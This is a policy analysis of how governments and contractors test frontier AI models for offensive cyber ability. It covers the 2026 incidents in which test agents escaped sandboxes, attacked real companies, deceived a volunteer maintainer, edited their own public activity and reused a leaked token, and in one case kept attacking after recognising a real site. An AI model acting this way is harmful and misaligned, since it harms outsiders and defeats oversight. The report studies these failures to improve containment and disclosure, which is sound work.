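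Staff time is a larger expense than computing. A monitor adds computing costs to each attempt, but building two network layers, maintaining local resources and checking every task requires experienced engineers. If the work took ten engineers nine weeks, an institute with more than 100 technical staff could spare them, but a team of ten could do nothing else during that time.

AISI warned about smaller evaluators because they do not have the same means to secure their tests. They could respond by testing less, avoiding the most capable models or accepting weaker containment. The first two would leave governments and the public with fewer independent results. The third would put outsiders at risk, and after one bad incident developers could stop trusting any evaluator.

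The AI Security Institute followed its sandboxing toolkit with an Engineering Playbook in June 2026, which made parts of its evaluation software public. A small team can start from such tools instead of designing its own, but it still has to configure them correctly, and the summer's incidents included several configuration failures. It also needs someone who can respond to alarms at night.

A national agency could let smaller evaluators run their tests inside an environment that it maintains. The agency would have to vet the users, keep their work separate and accept responsibility for agents that it had not configured. One well-defended environment would also be a more attractive target than many small ones, and a single fault could interrupt everybody's tests. Even so, for tests with safeguards disabled, sharing a secure environment is a better use of scarce engineers than asking every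 small team to build its own.

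## 2023 to 2026: working with red-team firms and other governments

Government test teams have relied on outside firms from the beginning. AISI has worked with firms including Trail of Bits in 2023 and, more recently, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

Irregular is the best documented of the three. According to ComplexDiscovery, it is a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs. It sells cyber evaluations to AI developers and has done research with AISI. It also ran the test environments from which several developers' models attacked real companies in 2026.

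### What a contractor offers

A contractor can bring existing tests, while an agency would need months to write as many from scratch. In February 2025, Irregular used its own cyber test suite in the security evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by late March several leading labs were using its evaluation platform.

Contractors can also work fast. Irregular's August 2026 post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, puts the company's usual turnaround at 48 to 72 hours. An evaluation typically involves thousands of simulations or more, run on the model due for release and at least one other for comparison. AISI's 2024 scheme allowed one to two weeks for automated tests with quality checks and reporting. Some of the time saved comes from checking less, since 5,000 simulations in 72 hours is more than one a minute, and people cannot read long transcripts that quickly.

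Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two further reasons for using outside partners. The partners offer more varied environments than the company could build alone, and they assess its models independently. The second reason is weaker for a government, because its own staff are already independent of the developer. A contractor that also works for developers may be less independent than those staff.

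In their research on token budgets, AISI and Irregular each ran their own private tasks and reached the same conclusion. Agreement between two separately written sets of tasks is better evidence than more tasks from one source, and neither organisation had to share its answers with the other.

### Shared secrets and shared suppliers

An outside evaluator may have access to an unreleased model, records of how to misuse it and the answers to secret tests, so each additional firm gives intruders another target. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft, manipulation and data theft, with nation states among the likely attackers.

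Agencies also need to protect the tasks from developers. A contractor that sells tests to both a government and AI companies may reuse ideas, and the overlap could inflate models' scores on the government's tests. An agency can limit this risk by buying exclusive rights to its tasks and having its own staff write some that no contractor sees.

Few firms do this work, so governments and developers may hire the same one. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent labs that had helped test its o3 model before release. A year later, three competing developers disclosed incidents involving Irregular's environments. If a government hires the same supplier to check a developer's result, an error in the supplier's method can affect both scores, and their agreement can look like confirmation.

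### Irregular's part in the 2026 incidents

The companies agree in their own statements that Irregular's environment had an unintended internet connection. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and wrote that neither company had known about the connection until Anthropic's July review. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar misconfiguration in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models. Meta is the third affected developer, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

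Irregular's post-mortem focuses on one scenario, in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The instructions gave the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. Irregular normally checks that such a name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but its check missed a little-known domain. In a few runs, models from more than one developer attacked the real site.

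Irregular put the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic's first review is consistent with this. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But incidents can still be common for a customer that runs many simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a set of 5,000 simulations has a 39% chance of producing at least one incident, and ten such sets would almost certainly produce one.

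Irregular also wrote that all the disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different scenario. The name collision explains one incident, but not why another model published a malicious software package or why a third scanned about 9,000 outside targets. All three incidents involved the unintended internet connection, and the post-mortem does not explain how it came about.

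Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular had given three incompatible explanations for the name collision: human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that somebody registers a matching domain after the test is written. Irregular proposed rechecking names continually, which would directly address only the last. Woodward also objected that the post gave no dates, didn't name who was responsible for the repairs and gave outsiders no way to verify them. AISI's report on its own incident had named the models, counted their actions and given the time of detection.

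These criticisms are mostly fair, except for The Record's claim that Irregular had not said whether it had notified the outsiders affected. The post-mortem states twice that they had been told. Irregular promised a white paper on safe cyber evaluations, including standards for internet access, but gave no publication date.

Irregular's commercial position matters most when it interprets the models' behaviour, because its customers make the models and it has an interest in the milder reading. It argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site's security was so weak that most frontier models could have broken in. This is reasonable as a judgement of the models' ability but much less convincing as a judgement of their behaviour, since Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised the site as real in all four runs and that this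 did not make it stop.

Scores published by a contractor require the same caution. In September, Irregular, which tests models for leading developers, published its own comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A testing company benefits if models look dangerous enough to need testing, but it also benefits from keeping developers happy. These interests could bias the scores in opposite directions, so a reader cannot simply correct for them. An agency can use such a comparison to decide what to test next, after asking who paid for it, who chose the models and whether the developer saw the text before publication.

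### Dividing responsibility in a contract

Anthropic listed several checks that could have prevented its incidents: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the runs, and reading more of the transcripts and network records afterwards. Both companies could have done this last check, but neither did enough of it. When a contract makes a check "joint", each side may assume that the other has done it.

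Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. This is a sensible start, but the documentation may not match the actual set-up. The division below is a judgement based on what failed in 2026.

| Duty | Contractor | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Builds and configures them | Tries to reach the internet from inside before each set of runs |
| Fictional targets | Checks every name against live domains just before use | Approves the list of systems the agent may attack |
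| Instructions to the agent | Supplies an accurate description of the environment | Writes the instructions and checks them against the environment |
| Monitoring | Watches live and can stop a run | Receives the logs and can also stop a run |
| Incidents | Preserves transcripts and reports within hours | Warns the developer and any outsiders affected |

The last row needs a deadline, as the dates of the summer's warnings show. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by July 24 and told Irregular on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident in its tests. AISI's alarm went off on July 28, but AISI did not inform OpenAI until August 3, the day before publication. During those six days, OpenAI could not look for the same behaviour in its other tests. An agency can send a brief warning before it has finished investigating.

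Confidentiality terms can also slow warnings. Irregular delayed its post-mortem until after its customers' announcements, as they wished. A contract should let the contractor immediately tell other customers about a dangerous fault, without naming the customer whose test exposed it. Irregular also recommended agreeing in advance how to share transcripts, which contain both evidence investigators need and details an attacker could use.

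Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A government agency should take the same view of tests its contractors run. Outsiders whose systems an agent attacks have signed no contract and will reasonably hold the government responsible for a test it commissioned.

### Who may publish, redact or delay

In autumn 2026, two developers published terms for outside evaluators to work inside their companies as embedded assessors. These assessors mostly examine whether models behave as intended and whether the company's monitoring would notice if they did not, so their work does not replace a government cyber test. But the terms cover difficulties that a government agency also faces when it examines a company's unreleased model and wants to publish the result.

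On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for the non-profit evaluator METR. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

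OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and it published the terms in unusual detail.

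| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
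| Further limit on publication | No company veto | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The limit on Transluce would be serious in cyber testing, because a developer may use its most capable model only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings and can act on them, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review. A government agency in this position should insist on the right to pass such results to ministers and security officials, even if it agrees not to publish them.

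*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes material, it can tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency". Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

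METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a short statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, METR found nothing in the redacted material that was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know what it is vouching for. An agency can add a similar statement to its own reports with almost no effort.

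OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software makers the same opportunity. The agreement between developer and assessor should set an end date for the delay, because a developer that may wait until it has finished repairs controls the date of publication. A low capability score exposes no weakness, so there is no reason to delay publishing it.

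It is best to settle these terms before anything goes wrong. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI citing reports of restrictions on independent auditing of the company's summer incidents. Even if those reports are wrong, a company under public pressure is in a poor position to negotiate access generously.

### Independence and the small pool of evaluators

Voluntary access has a more basic weakness. A month before the agreement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and would have only the authority the company chose to allow it. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and wrote that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

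Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and a place to work. Such rules cover money but not friendships or shared workplaces. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

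Even an imperfect outside review can uncover problems that a company has missed. Anthropic had to give METR complete records, and it found its fourth incident while assembling the transcripts, before METR had read them.

Some critics also object that developers have entrusted difficult security work to a few young, specialised organisations. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some in the cybersecurity community criticised the companies for poorly secured sandboxes. Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before it started selling tests.

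The specialists reply that testing a model takes skills that ordinary security firms may lack. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how an evaluation can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Irregular pointed out that conventional monitoring tools flag most of what an agent is supposed to do in a hacking test, so they are bad at finding the one attack aimed at a real company.

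Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different parts of the job. The failures in Irregular's environment included an open network path and an inadequate domain-name check, which an experienced security firm might well have caught. Judging whether a model has shown its full ability requires AI expertise. An agency can therefore hire a conventional firm to attack the test environment and AI specialists to run the evaluation inside it. Anthropic has added the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, another outside evaluator, to its own pool.

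Legislation may widen the pool further. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the requirement, which begins in 2028. The law addresses Gyges's objection about authority, because a developer cannot cancel a legally required audit if it dislikes the findings. Yearly audits are still too infrequent to replace tests before release, since Anthropic alone announced three Mythos models between April and September 2026.

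### Joint tests by the international network

Britain wanted to share the work with other governments as well as companies. In May 2024 it announced a partnership with Canada's new AI safety institute that included staff exchanges. UK AISI also set out a plan for a network of such institutes, which would divide the testing among themselves so that developers would not have to deal with each country separately.

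The network began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It later dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and shifted its emphasis to the science of measurement.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine of the ten members tested AI agents together. Its list of participants does not include the United States. Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and treated the scores as secondary, so they identified the models in Singapore's tests only by letter.

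Singapore's tests used 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. Most of the tasks came from public collections, and the participants rewrote questions written for chatbots as instructions for agents. They translated the tasks from English into eight other languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged the transcripts, and people reviewed the results.

Several of the lessons also apply to cyber tests, including one about what counts as a pass. The tests behind these lessons measured safe behaviour, so an agent passed if it refused a harmful request and failed if it refused a harmless one. A test of offensive ability would count refusing the harmful request as a failed attempt. Two countries can therefore give the same agent the same task and correctly record opposite results, unless they first agree on what they are measuring.

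The exercise also measured how reliable AI judges were. The discrepancy rate is the percentage of tasks on which the judge and the human reviewer disagree about the result, counting only tasks the human could assess. The reviewers could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own and made the rate too low. An agency that wants a stricter check can hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

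Some of the public tests used a language model to invent the responses of tools such as a bank's payment system. The responses varied from run to run, so results in different languages could not be compared fairly. The participants instead wrote fixed simulated tools, which were less realistic but gave every agent the same conditions and could not affect a real bank. In the British-led cyber tests, the participants separately analysed changes to the prompt and bugs in the virtual machines, since either can change a score even if the model stays the same.

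Joint work among nine participants is better suited to developing methods than to issuing urgent warnings, because they have to agree on tasks, translate them and compare human judgements. They cannot expect to move as quickly as the British and American institutes, which published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 one week after its release. A small agency has reason to join the network for training and common methods, and to make separate arrangements with one or two close partners for early results.

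The network's guidance for outside evaluators has similar limits. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers existing automatically scored tests and leaves tests of agents, safeguards and human uplift to other documents. It helps countries compare results by separating scoring, which should always be done in the same way, from prompting, which may need to differ between models to bring out each one's best performance. It also warns that automation draws evaluators towards what a computer can mark. In cyber tests, this favours measuring captured flags over stealth, although stealth matters just as much to a defender.

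### Shared tools and testing elsewhere

AISI has shared Inspect with other testers since May 2024 and added the Engineering Playbook two years later. Singapore ran its share of the joint exercise with the tool Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Inspect and Moonshot both come with many public tests, so a new team can quickly learn to run an evaluation and reproduce others' results. The team will still need harder, private tasks to test a current frontier model.

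Governments outside Britain and the United States have published more on the safety of ordinary AI products than on offensive cyber capabilities. Singapore's media and technology regulator has issued a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. France contributed one of the public collections used in the joint exercise, and France and South Korea each ran variations of their own.

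The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers' tests to have internal validity, meaning that the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test. The tests must also have external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test, and be reproducible. The Cybench runs in which agents found the answers online would lack internal validity, no matter who ran them.

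Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the joint exercise, including phishing and impersonation, with the simulated tools to run them. A new team could realistically produce a set of this size. A national cyber agency that knows its own country's payment systems, languages and common attacks can write tasks that larger partners could not easily write, and offer them in exchange for results on models it cannot access.

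## 2023 to January 2027: thresholds for reporting a concerning result

An evaluator who finds something worrying has to decide whether to report it, how soon and to whom. Three kinds of event call for this decision. A model may reach a level of ability that makes serious attacks much easier, as OpenAI concluded about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Something may go wrong during testing, as when AISI's test agents targeted strangers in July. Or a test may uncover a weakness in systems people already use, such as a browser or an encryption method.

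Officials who prepare national defences need to hear about a new ability, the people an agent has attacked need to hear about an incident, and whoever can repair a weakness should hear about it first. The rules for each also developed separately. By the end of 2026, legal reporting duties mainly covered incidents, company policy mostly governed the reporting of abilities, and professional custom governed the reporting of weaknesses.

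### The computing threshold of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, created the first US requirement to report on the most advanced AI models. A company that was developing a large enough model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protections for the model's weights, and its red-team test results. The order listed finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as one subject of those tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

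The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common approximation for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so the government would have heard about a model before anyone could test it.

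The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, compares possible thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It points out that computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to cyber risk. A threshold based on training also misses ability that appears after training. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps of The Last Ones when AISI gave it ten times as many tokens, with no further training.

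President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports. His own order of June 2026 instead set a threshold based on measured cyber ability, with no duty to report. The European Union still bases its threshold on computing power. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ operations or the developer learns that it will.

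### Cyber thresholds in developers' own frameworks

The United States does not require developers to report concerning results, and the most detailed public thresholds for cyber capabilities are in the developers' own safety frameworks. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, the company's main obligation is to add safeguards. The table paraphrases thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum had collected by February 2026.

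| Developer | Ability or outcome that counts |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish |
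| Meta | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical new flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |

Most of the frameworks focus on models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and on models that carry out whole attacks alone. They focus much less on what a state's best hackers could do with the same models. The Forum acknowledged that such attackers may be able to cause the most harm, even if they gain less from the tools at first. A national cyber agency has more reason than a developer to study this case, and has better information about those attackers.

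### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, includes two relevant levels, "High" and "Critical". Both definitions involve zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company's explanation that a model reaches "High" if it can either develop working remote exploits for zero-days in well-defended systems or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

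OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical". The first is that the model can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

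OpenAI first treated a released model as "High" in February 2026, and no model up to GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that level. On August 6, after a few days of testing Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model was "Critical", and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

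Some coverage missed that the finding was preliminary. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, first wrote that the company had assessed Astra's abilities as "critical", but later quoted the weaker wording. An agency that acts on early evidence should expect the same confusion and say plainly which tests it has yet to run.

OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the slowdown to both the Astra evidence and the Hugging Face breach, and a later statement describes the pause as following the breach. The Astra finding also led OpenAI to expand its monitoring. It already monitored training and evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and after August 7 it monitored every use of Astra with tools.

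On September 1, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" definition. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported before the release.

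OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain. A rule that applies when a company cannot rule out a dangerous ability puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But OpenAI wrote the definition, ran most of the tests, judged the result and decided its own safeguards were good enough for release. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that frontier companies had repeatedly shown that outsiders could not assume they would do the right thing on their own. OpenAI also plans to revise the framework. A developer can therefore move its own threshold just as its models approach it, but would find it harder to move one set in law.

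Nick Mo, head of Ridge Security Technology, objected that open-weight models already had similar abilities, so limiting one company's customers would achieve little. Published measurements do not support the claim that open-weight models had abilities similar to Astra's. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Astra later scored 100% on the same benchmark. Mo's objection may become stronger as open-weight models catch up.

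A more serious criticism is that the strictest controls came too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only "High". A model rated below "Critical" could therefore already break out of its containment, and tighter containment at "High" might have prevented the breach.

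### Why words and scores do not match

The developers' definitions describe real-world harm, so someone has to decide which scores on the chosen test tasks would meet them. Several kinds of wording in the definitions make this difficult.

Several frameworks refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help for an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers have to judge for themselves how much help this means, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable. If an uplift study found that a model raised beginners' success rate by 20 percentage points, two developers could still disagree about whether that was significant.

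OpenAI counted Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system as evidence for "Critical", but Irregular reported in the same month that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings may be correct, because they probably use "hardened" for different levels of protection. The industry has no agreed standard for a well-protected system, so an agency that adopts a definition based on hardened targets has to specify the software version, the security settings and whether anybody is watching for intruders.

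The "Critical" definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI described expert tests against one browser and one operating system. Even if an evaluator had picked these two at random from all such systems, two successes out of two would be consistent with a true rate as low as 34%, using the same Wilson interval as before. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. The ExploitBench results add little because the benchmark uses known vulnerabilities in a single program, and the definition concerns unknown ones.

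A success rate also means little unless the test's computing budget is known. In July, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported this warning from AISI. If a threshold specifies only the rate, a developer can stay below it by running the test with less computing power.

A numerical threshold would settle some of these disputes, but only while the tests remained useful. During 2026, models reached the top of several tests within months, and every new model would soon have crossed a threshold tied to one of them. A threshold described in words stays useful for longer, and experts can apply it to attacks that the tests don't cover. Scores are better used as evidence for a judgement expressed in words, provided the evaluator states before testing what evidence would change that judgement.

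### The NCSC's warning of December 1

A government can respond to a finding about a model's abilities by warning the public, without announcing that it has crossed a threshold. The NCSC did this on December 1, 2026, the day AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range. The range contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

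The National Cyber Security Centre's warning was reasonable, even though the evidence for it came from an undefended range where GPT-6.2 Astra had a head start. Reducing exposure and patching quickly also protect against human attackers, so the advice would have been worth following even if AISI had overestimated the models. The centre would need much stronger evidence to ask organisations to do something expensive and otherwise useless.

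### Three sets of rules for incidents

An incident is easier to define than an ability because it has already happened, but California, New York and the European Union chose different definitions and deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

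| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same events, after amendments that brought the act closer to California's | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
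| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
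| Events during testing | Covered if they meet the definition, with an exception for some evaluations | Much the same | Covered, because the Code applies throughout a model's life |
| Duty on a government evaluator | None | None | None |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Attempted attacks and small intrusions therefore fall outside most of the definition of a reportable incident. Even if no harm occurs, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

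The incidents of summer 2026 show how narrow SB 53's reporting requirement is. AISI's agents deceived a volunteer software maintainer, not the model's developer, and AISI found no resulting harm, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report from Anthropic or OpenAI. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that OpenAI had built. A lawyer would have to decide whether they did so by deception, and whether the breach demonstrated the increase in catastrophic risk that the law requires.

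The EU Code is more likely to cover such events because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. Anthropic had identified its first three intrusions by July 24 and told the public on July 30. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied from July 24, it would have expired on July 29. Anthropic did not necessarily miss a deadline, because a developer can report to the AI Office privately and would first have to decide whether the breaches were serious enough to report.

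All three texts place their duties on developers. They do not cover a national testing body, even when its own staff chose the settings that led to an incident. The developer may still have to report an event involving its model, but it cannot do so until the evaluator tells it what happened. A government evaluator can close this gap without a new law by promising to notify developers quickly.

The American guidance of October 2026 asks for more than the state laws do, because it covers control incidents even if they harm nobody. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions in the AISI incident might qualify. OpenAI explained that the model reused an access token that another agent had left in public, and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server was set up incorrectly, and nobody found evidence that an outside system had contacted it. The incident is far below California's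 reporting threshold, but other test teams could learn from it. Because the guidance is voluntary, they will hear about such events only if an organisation chooses to report them.

Congress could change the arrangement by passing a federal bill introduced in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, reports that it combines incident reporting and independent audits with emergency powers, and would override state law on three specific functions. A single federal deadline would be simpler for developers, but it would help an evaluator only if the definition of an incident included events without serious injury.

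### Whom AISI told, and when

AISI told GitHub about the July incident before publishing its report, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. AISI also contacted other affected parties directly. OpenAI heard about the incident on August 3, six days after the alarm.

Neither state law applied, but for comparison, the six-day delay was well within California's 15-day deadline and twice New York's 72-hour deadline. AISI had already stopped the attack, so the delay did not prolong it. However, it held up any search for the same behaviour elsewhere, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also available to the public.

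The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared how the summer's incidents were discovered and disclosed. Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The organisations affected by Anthropic's first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, had not noticed them when Anthropic found them.

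These delays show that a deadline that starts at discovery does not limit how long an incident can go unreported. Anthropic found a seven-month-old incident in August, and a developer that reports such an incident within 15 days of finding it has complied with California's law. A developer that never searches its records has nothing to report. A shorter deadline would not help in either case. Live monitoring and regular searches of old transcripts would do more, because developers would find incidents sooner.

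Investigators also need reliable records. One of AISI's agents had edited its own public activity, so anybody who relied on the public page alone would have seen a false history. Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to keep independent logs that an agent cannot change. AISI's record was also incomplete because it had received only summaries of the models' reasoning from the developers' systems, and it cautioned that these might be less faithful than the original.

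Britain had no published rule for such cases. On September 4, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, about the Hugging Face incident. She asked what reporting requirements existed, whether he thought they were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Narayan told Parliament that the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill describes how severe an incident must be, but leaves the detailed reporting thresholds to be set sector by sector with regulators and the organisations concerned (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*). This suits a power company or a hospital, where a regulator can say how long an outage has to last before it matters, but it suits AI incidents less well. An agent that attacks one volunteer's software project may interrupt no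 essential service, although the same behaviour elsewhere could. A parliamentary question in March 2026 was about whether the bill's criteria would capture new kinds of failure in autonomous systems within critical infrastructure (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Weaknesses in software that people use

Long before AI models could find software weaknesses, security researchers reported them through coordinated disclosure. The finder privately gives the software's maintainer enough detail to reproduce the fault, and the maintainer confirms it and releases a fix. The finder publishes afterwards, or after an agreed period if no fix appears. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to act, while the private period keeps the details from attackers.

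A government evaluator must also decide whether to disclose a flaw found in tests, because the government's intelligence agencies may want to use it. Britain and the United States both have an "equities process" in which officials weigh the benefit of repairing a flaw against its value for intelligence. A civilian institute can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing in advance to report such flaws to the maintainer. This is harder for an agency like the NSA, which also conducts its own operations.

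Frontier models strain the procedure because they find so many vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones when NCSC New Zealand published *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. If reviewers could confirm 20 reports a day, they would need 100 working days to confirm 2,000, which is longer than Project Zero's usual deadline for a repair. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they may receive several reports of the same flaw from different companies. Some reports will also be false alarms, as some were in AISI's trial on its own platform.

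The June 2026 order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse partly to deal with this. The Treasury runs it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and companies take part voluntarily. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), its main tasks are to coordinate searches so that participants do not duplicate work, find and confirm vulnerabilities, and help decide which repairs and updates should come first.

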